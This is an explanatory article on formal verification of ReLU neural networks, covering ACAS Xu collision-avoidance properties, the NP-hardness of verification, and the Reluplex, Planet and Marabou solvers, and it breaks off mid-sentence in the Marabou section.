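# Complete verification of neural networks: how the tools scaled from Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

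## What it means to verify a trained network completely

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained neural network does on every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it, for instance that no small change to a certain photograph changes the label the network assigns, and tries either to prove the claim or to find an input that violates it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always does one or the other. Researchers named the verification of learned behavior as a goal in 2015, in the priorities set out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

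Engineers have long proved properties of ordinary software, working from code that people wrote and can read. A trained network is a long list of numbers produced by an optimization procedure, and nobody can check it by reading them.

### Networks, regions and counterexamples

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds them up together with a constant, the bias. The result is its weighted sum z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z, and the usual choice in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). A positive z goes through unchanged and a negative z becomes 0. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b,

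h = ReLU(W · h_previous + b),

and the last layer normally leaves out the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, when those numbers no longer change, so the verifier has a complete description of the function f that the network computes.

The ReLU is the only nonlinear part of that function. Once you know which ReLUs are on (z positive) and which are off, the rest is multiplication by constants and addition. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

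A property has an input half and an output half. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the methods, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where X is the input region and Y the set of acceptable outputs. X is often a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. A counterexample is a point in X whose output falls outside Y, and a single one is enough to sink the property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has about the smallest possible case: take f(x) = x and claim that every input within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 lies in the region, its output is 0.99, and the claim is false.

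Most tools search for a counterexample, which is an input x in X for which f(x) is not in Y. If the tool finds one, the problem is satisfiable (SAT) and the tool has falsified the property. If it shows that none exists, the problem is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the tool has proved the property.

### Why testing is not enough

Running the network on many inputs cannot replace complete verification, because even a small box contains far too many points to test. A grid of 100 values per input has 10 billion points for a network with five inputs, and 10^6144 for a 32-by-32-pixel color image, which has 3,072 inputs. Even testing the whole grid would leave the points between its values unchecked.

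An adversarial attack searches more cleverly, using the network's gradients to move from a starting point toward a wrong answer. It often finds counterexamples quickly, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by building networks to defeat such attacks. They picked random points inside the input regions and trained each network to misclassify those points while correctly classifying any inputs an attack found. Then they discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. These networks are artificial, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks hide such points, but it does show that a failed attack doesn't prove a network has no counterexamples.

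Some tools still rely on search. SobolBox, an entrant in the field's yearly competition, evaluates a network at well-spread points, then searches from the most promising ones for the extremes of the output. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it reports the property as proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developer's description of such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers penalized two of SobolBox's answers on a benchmark of 21 problems built from image generators.

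### Local robustness, and a rule for an aircraft

Image classifiers mostly face one type of property, local robustness. Take an image x0 that the network labels correctly as class i, and let every pixel value move by at most ε. The property is that class i keeps the highest score throughout:

- input region: every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value
- output condition: y_i > y_j for every other class j

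Typical values of ε are small. One competition benchmark uses 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Each proof is local and covers only the neighborhood of one image.

For a network that steers something, engineers write down rules instead. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turning advice to an uncrewed aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers scored each possible piece of advice in advance over a grid of 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They trained a neural network to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space.

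Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced a verifier of that name, worked with a version that divides the job among 45 networks. There is one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50, and takes five inputs:

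- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. In these networks the lowest score determines the advisory, whereas Julian and colleagues use the opposite convention.

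Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the system. The third reads, in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
- output condition: the "clear of conflict" score is not the lowest of the five

A ψ of π, about 3.14, would mean exactly opposite headings, so this is a head-on encounter, with the aircraft closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second and less than a second apart horizontally. Katz and colleagues applied the rule to 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation was at least a minute away, presumably because no turn is needed in those cases.

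The other nine properties vary widely in scope. Property 5 covers a narrow slice of the input space, where a nearby intruder is approaching from the left, and requires the network to advise a strong right turn. Property 7 requires that one network, the one for large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn anywhere in its input range. In the competition, an instance is one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

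Proving such a rule doesn't show that the network gives the right advice. Property 3 would still hold if the network advised a turn in the wrong direction, because it only rules out "clear of conflict". *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operational logic is the certified tables, which the networks only approximate. The five networks it compared with the tables agreed on 92 to 99% of states where the table has "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. A proof about the networks therefore doesn't carry over to the tables. Verifiers are tested on ACAS Xu because the networks are small and the rules have a practical meaning.

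### A network small enough to settle by hand

Three hundred ReLUs are too many to follow on paper. Two are not. Take inputs x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and let

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = h1 + h2

The property to settle is y ≤ 2.5.

Over this input region z1 runs from −2 to 2, and so does z2. Numbers that enclose a neuron's weighted sum over the whole region are its pre-activation bounds, written l and u. Here l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. Because l is below 0 and u above it, either ReLU may be on or off depending on the input, and such a ReLU is unstable. Two unstable ReLUs give four on/off patterns. Each pattern holds on its own triangle of the input square, and within that triangle y is linear:

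| h1 | h2 | Where the pattern holds | y there | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so each row needs only three evaluations. In the first row the corners are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), where y is 0, 2 and 2. The four triangles cover the square, so the maximum over the whole square is 2, and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the same table would give a counterexample, x1 = x2 = 1.

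### Sound, complete and "unknown"

Checking every pattern is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, and complete, meaning that it settles every instance given enough time. A tool can be either one without the other. For example, a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound but would settle no instances.

(Papers draw this line in different places. Liu and colleagues make it part of completeness that every reported violation is real. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes genuine counterexamples part of soundness.)

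Sound but incomplete verifiers are common because they are fast. They replace the true set of outputs with a larger, simpler one, called a relaxation. In the toy network, h1 and h2 are each at most 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct and requires no case analysis. But 4 is above 2.5, so the bound doesn't settle the property, and a tool that stopped there would have to answer "unknown". The bound is loose because no input makes h1 and h2 both equal 2.

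An "unknown" result means only that the tool failed to decide whether the property holds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline in the 2026 competition, runs an attack, computes bounds, and then stops. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 properties and falsifying 47. SuperSimple proved 54 and falsified 38. Of the 94 it left open, 85 were true and 9 were false.

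A verifier can also give wrong answers even when its method has been proven sound. The proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that heuristics inside the underlying solvers can break the guarantee. Verifiers can also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find errors in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also note that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance of one benchmark, a result the organizers later traced to a problem with an external solver.

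### The price of checking every pattern

Enumeration is sound and complete, but it can require solving too many linear problems to be practical. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of activation patterns, so n of them give up to 2^n patterns, each a separate linear problem.

The actual number of patterns can be below that maximum because many patterns may match no input. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three first-layer ReLUs on two inputs can produce at most seven of the eight patterns. A smaller input region can also reduce the number. If the toy network's inputs are restricted to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both weighted sums stay between 0.25 and 1.25, so both ReLUs are always on and only one row is left.

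Katz and colleagues report that solvers which split on every ReLU do run into the worst case in practice, and that the approach works only for very small networks. An ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, activation patterns. Checking a billion patterns a second would take more than 10^73 years. A usable complete verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without solving each one individually.

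## Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard

Checking up to 2^n activation patterns one at a time takes too long, and there is strong reason to doubt that any other method would be fast on every network. In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

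"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The input's length is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

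### A counterexample has a short certificate

Katz and colleagues argued that a counterexample can serve as the certificate, because it can be checked by running the network on it and looking at the output. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits a counterexample might need. If some network had only counterexamples with exponentially many digits, reading one would take exponential time.

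Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern as the certificate instead, at one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU turns into linear conditions:

- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0

Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network's constraints and the inequalities for the input region and the forbidden outputs form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the two-ReLU network from the previous section, the pattern "on, on" is a certificate that the claim y ≤ 1.9 is false, because the linear program for that pattern has a solution with y = 2.

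The same argument closes the gap in the original proof. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length. So if a network has any counterexample, it has a short one. The paper's proof covers every piecewise linear activation function, but it doesn't apply to smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which have no linear pieces to guess.

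No one knows of a comparable certificate for true properties, since a proof has to rule out every activation pattern. VNN-COMP's organizers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs only as a longer-term goal.

### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If any such formula can be quickly translated into a network whose counterexamples are exactly the satisfying assignments, then a fast complete verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

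Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. The clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

If at least one literal is 1, the number inside the ReLU is 0 or less and the expression equals 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the expression equals 0. Katz and colleagues build one such gadget per clause and add the outputs. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

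This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but linear inequalities on the inputs can only confine each one to the interval [0, 1], and fractions break the construction. If every input is ½, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the formula.

To keep fractions out, Katz and colleagues picked a small number ε and required, for each input,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε.

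They meant this condition to admit only values within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that for ε up to ½ it admits every x in [0, 1]. At x = ½, for example, both ReLUs are off, so the left side is 0 and the condition holds. With the gadget as published, every formula would therefore give a network with a counterexample, including unsatisfiable ones.

The repair is small. Sälzer and Lange require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to equal 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues also fixed the gadget, in a different way, in an extended version of 2021, but Sälzer and Lange note that it still has the gap about digits.) *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses a shorter condition:

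x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

The left side equals x when x ≤ ½ and 1 − x when x ≥ ½, so on [0, 1] it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

### One formula worked through

Take three variables and three clauses:

(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3)

Each clause becomes one ReLU, which outputs 1 when a 0/1 input violates the clause:

- r1 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)
- r2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)
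- r3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

The network has two outputs:

- y1 = 1 − r1 − r2 − r3
- y2 = the sum, over the three inputs, of ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2·x_i − 1)

Since x_i = ReLU(x_i) on [0, 1], the network can use ReLU(x_i) in place of x_i and needs only one hidden layer, with three ReLUs for the clauses and six for the inputs. The property to verify is that no point in [0, 1]³ gives both y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

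| Input (x1, x2, x3) | r1, r2, r3 | y1 | y2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | violates the first clause |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | not a 0/1 input |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | counterexample |

The counterexample translates back into a satisfying assignment: x1 and x2 true, x3 false.

Three variables allow eight different clauses that use each variable once. If the formula includes all eight, every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the property becomes true. The network now has 14 ReLUs. It still reaches y1 = 1 at the center of the cube and y2 = 0 at the corners, but never both at the same point. A verifier that bounds the two outputs separately can't prove this property, even if its bounds are exact.

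A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLUs, so 100 variables and 500 clauses give 700 ReLUs. Constructing this network takes polynomial time, which completes the proof.

### How simple the hard networks can be

Sälzer and Lange showed that hardness requires neither two outputs nor an unusual property. Their simplest network has one hidden layer and a single output y, which adds ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½) over the n inputs and subtracts the clause ReLUs. The added part is the total distance of the inputs from ½, which is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. So y = n/2 at satisfying assignments and nowhere else. In the example above, y is 1.5 at (1, 1, 0), 0.5 at (0, 1, 0) and 0 at the center.

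This is already a local robustness question, with the center of the cube as the given input and ε = ½. We can add a second class to the network with a constant score of n/2. That class has the higher score at the center, and its score stays strictly higher throughout the cube if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment. Rescaling the first layer shrinks the cube to any chosen ε.

Restricting the weights doesn't help either. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. The proof only requires that these values be available as weights and biases, which is easily true of trained networks.

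### Few inputs, many layers

Networks built from formulas have one input per variable, but ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which limits how many on/off patterns its ReLUs can show. Fifty planes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so the 50 ReLUs in the first layer can show at most that many patterns, out of 2^50, or about 10^15. Each later layer can cut every piece into at most the same number again. Six layers can therefore produce at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces. That is far below the 2^300 patterns counted earlier, but checking that many at a billion pieces a second would still take more than 10^21 years.

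*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general running time for listing all of a network's linear pieces and solving a linear program on each. With d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden layer, a verifier can do this in time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial. This is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. A running time with d in a separate factor would be much better, because five inputs would then contribute only a large constant factor and the rest would grow slowly with the size of the network.

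That hope is probably unfounded. Froese and colleagues translate a graph problem into a network with one hidden layer. Each node in the graph has one of k colors, and the problem is to decide whether one can pick a node of each color so that all k are connected to each other. The network has k inputs, each representing the choice of one node. Its maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Because the network has only k inputs, known lower bounds for the graph problem carry over to verification. These bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis is true, listing the pieces is essentially optimal in the worst case.

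Froese and colleagues show that even with a single input, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows how one input can replace many by encoding a whole truth assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, true, false) becomes 0.113 in base 4, or 23/64. For inputs of this form, the network outputs 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

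### Approximate answers and noisy weights

One might seek only an approximate answer, such as a rough value of the robust radius, the largest ε for which a network is locally robust at a given input. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) credits Weng and colleagues (2018) with showing that verification is hard to approximate in polynomial time, even with one output, if the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues go further for the maximum output of a network, showing that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within any constant factor unless P = NP. Any such approximation must be 0 when the maximum is 0 and positive when the maximum is positive, and telling those two cases apart is already NP-hard.

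Another objection is that the hard networks depend on exact weights, such as 1 and ½, arranged so that everything cancels, and that training never produces such an arrangement. Perhaps a little random noise in the weights would make every network easy to verify. Noise of this kind explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its bad worst case.

Adding random noise to a network's parameters does not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The proof starts from formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or so far from it that every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. The corresponding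 network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m otherwise. Both this gap and the combined effect of the noise grow with m, but at this noise level the gap is larger. The noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A complete verifier with polynomial expected running time on every noisy network would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for all of NP, which few researchers believe exists.

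In Soltanalian's theorem, an adversary can still choose the network before noise is added, and the report does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### What the theorem leaves open

If P ≠ NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every instance, and a sound verifier can do so only if it sometimes answers "unknown". These results don't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. Training isn't designed to encode logic puzzles, but no theorem here shows that it produces hard instances or that it avoids them.

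The total number of ReLUs also predicts difficulty poorly. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, and the same reasoning applies when only the number of unstable ReLUs is bounded. With 20 unstable ReLUs, solving about a million linear programs is enough to decide whether the property holds.

The competition includes instances made directly from the hardness proof. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed this benchmark, SAT ReLU, to catch bugs, because the right answers are known in advance, which is rarely true of trained networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that it was already part of the previous year's competition. The benchmark has 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses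 per variable. Each formula becomes a network with the same layout as the worked example, with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, an output for the clauses and an output that rejects fractions. The time limits average about 100 seconds.

In 2026 four tools reportedly settled all 100. A hundred variables allow about 10^30 assignments, so none of the tools can have tried them all, but a search can rule out many at once. Suppose it fixes x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The clause (x1 or not x2 or x3) then forces x3 to be 1, and other clauses may force more variables. If this leads to a contradiction, the search can rule out every assignment with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Formulas with few clauses are easy because they tend to have many satisfying assignments, and a search is likely to find one. A random formula with 100 variables and 100 clauses has about 2 × 10^24 on average, since each clause excludes only an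 eighth of all assignments.

A perfect score here doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, which concerns how running time grows on the worst formulas as they get longer. A hundred random formulas with at most 100 variables can't test that. Dedicated SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size in a fraction of a second, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

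## SMT solving: Reluplex and its successors

SAT solvers work only with variables that are true or false, while a network computes with real numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) covers problems that mix the two. An SMT solver pairs a SAT solver with a theory solver for one kind of mathematics, here linear equations and inequalities over the reals. The SAT solver makes the yes/no choices, and the theory solver checks whether any real numbers fit them. If none do, the SAT solver backtracks and tries others. This scheme is called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory.

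A ReLU with input z and output h is easy to write as a choice between two linear cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In a general-purpose SMT solver, the SAT solver treats a network's n ReLUs as n unrelated choices, because the weights that connect them appear only in the theory solver's equations. The SAT solver can therefore rule out an impossible combination only by trying it, and in the worst case it tries all 2^n.

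Before 2017, only tiny networks had been fully verified this way. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, reports that Pulina and Tacchella used networks with 6 nodes in 2010, and that 26 nodes were already a challenge for Scheibler and colleagues in 2015. Katz and colleagues put the limit at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Pulina and Tacchella replaced their networks' smooth sigmoid activations with piecewise linear approximations, which they refined whenever the solver returned a counterexample that didn't hold for the real network. Some later methods scaled further by limiting what they checked. Bastani and colleagues (2016) looked only at regions so small that no ReLU changes state, and Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the continuous region with a finite set of points.

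### Simplex with broken ReLUs

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", builds on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable, together with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, the basic one, in terms of nonbasic variables. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. Two operations repair them:

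- An update changes a nonbasic variable and recomputes every basic variable that depends on it.
- A pivot rearranges an equation so that a basic variable and a nonbasic one trade places. Simplex needs this because it can only change nonbasic variables directly.

If all variables end up within their bounds, simplex has found a solution. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can change within its own bounds to bring the basic variable closer to its bounds, there is no solution.

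Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for the weighted sum and h for the output. The tableau doesn't force h to equal max(0, z), so a pair can temporarily violate the ReLU, just as a variable can temporarily violate its bounds in simplex. Reluplex repairs all the bounds first. Then it picks a broken pair and either sets z to h or sets h to max(0, z), pivoting first if the variable it changes is basic. This may push other variables out of bounds, and the cycle starts again.

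The two-ReLU network from the first section shows how this goes. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5, so the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 2.5. The tableau is

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = h1 + h2

and every variable starts at 0. The only other bounds are h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0.

| Step | x1, x2 | z1, h1 | z2, h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
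| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | y is below 2.5 |
| 1. Pivot y with h1, set y to 2.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 2.5 | first pair |
| 2. Pivot z1 with x1, set z1 to 2.5 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1; second pair |
| 3. Two more pivots bring x1 and then x2 to 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 2.5 | first pair |
| 4. Pivot h1 with h2, set h1 to 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0.5 | 2.5 | second pair |
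| 5. Pivot z2 with x2, set z2 to 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | first pair |

From step 3 on, each repair moves an error of 0.5 from one pair to the other. The two outputs have to add up to 2.5, but z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Repairs alone would go on forever here. When a query does have a solution, repairs can be enough. The worked example in the Reluplex paper, which also has two ReLUs, reaches a solution without splitting.

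To guarantee that it terminates, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair. Once a pair reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at 5, the solver splits the problem into one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, and has to rule out both. The hope is that only a few ReLUs will need splitting.

### Tighter bounds and longer jumps back

Bound tightening often makes a split unnecessary. Each equation in the tableau limits its basic variable, whatever the current values are. In the toy network, z1 = x1 + x2 gives z1 ≤ 2, so h1 ≤ 2 as well. After step 4 the tableau contains h2 = y − h1. Since y is at least 2.5 and h1 is at most 2, h2 must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so the second ReLU must be on. The same argument with h1 and h2 swapped shows that the first must be on too. With both ReLUs on, y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. Reluplex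 can therefore prove the property without splitting, whereas the table of activation patterns needed four cases.

The solver can also use contradictions between bounds to decide how far to backtrack. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and then derives a lower bound for some variable that exceeds the variable's upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the first five splits, nothing the solver tries under splits 6, 7 and 8 can remove it, so the solver can undo all three at once. SAT solvers have long done this, and the technique is called conflict analysis.

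SMT solvers usually compute with exact fractions, but a large network can take millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers. Every 5,000 pivots they measured the accumulated rounding error, and if it exceeded 10^−6 they rebuilt the tableau from the original equations. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

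### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose tools on two of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They gave each tool four hours for each of eight simple questions of the form "can this output be at least c?"

| Tool | Type | Solved, of 8 | Times in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 |
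| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | linear and integer programming | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU pairs | 8 | 2 to 93 |

According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could answer without splitting into cases and timed out whenever it couldn't. However, all eight questions had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the tools find solutions but not how well they prove that none exist, which verifying a property requires.

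The main experiment did test proofs. Katz and colleagues ran the ten ACAS Xu properties on the networks to which each applied:

| Property | Networks and result | Total hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 proved | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 falsified | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
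| 6 | 1 proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8 | 1 falsified | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The totals are 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The finished runs alone took about ten days of computing. Property 3, the head-on encounter from the first section, took 11 minutes per network on average. The competition now allows under two minutes. Property 7 is among the instances that three tools settled in 2026.

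Reluplex explored far fewer than the worst case of 2^300 ReLU patterns. For property 1 it made about 37,000 splits per network, and the reported depth of nested splits did not exceed 69 of the 300 ReLUs on any property. Katz and colleagues often saw bound tightening fix all the remaining ReLUs after the solver had split on about a tenth of the total.

Not all of the counterexamples revealed real problems. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. The counterexample to Property 8 exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations,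 and the plan was to retrain the network.

The size of the input region can greatly affect how long a proof takes. In a smaller experiment on local robustness, Katz and colleagues tested one network at five input points, trying five distances around each. For the slowest point, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and just over four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by placing two copies of a network side by side, but succeeded only on small networks.

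### Planet: a SAT solver with a linear picture of the network

Ehlers published Planet in the same year as Reluplex. It leaves the search to a SAT solver, MiniSat, and before each branching step it checks a linear approximation of the whole network. A fixed ReLU enters this approximation exactly. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation bounds l and u, Planet allows every pair (z, h) in the triangle

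- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

If this looser problem has no solution, the current branch contains no counterexample. In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last line becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2 than the bound of 4 from treating the neurons separately.

Planet could handle max-pooling layers, which Reluplex didn't support. Ehlers tried it on a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, of which only 18 were ReLUs and 48 were max-pooling nodes. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8%, except those in a margin at the edges, could not make the network classify it as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it timed out after four hours.

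Ehlers also tested 500 robustness queries on a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. Both improved greatly when he gave them Planet's linear constraints, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from these constraints, which another solver could use just as well.

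### Marabou and the sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, was released in 2019 as a rewrite of the same procedure. As in the toy run, repairing one pair could still break another without bringing the search closer to a solution. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) replaced the one-at-a-time repairs with a single number that measures how far all the ReLUs are from being satisfied.

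The error of one ReLU is

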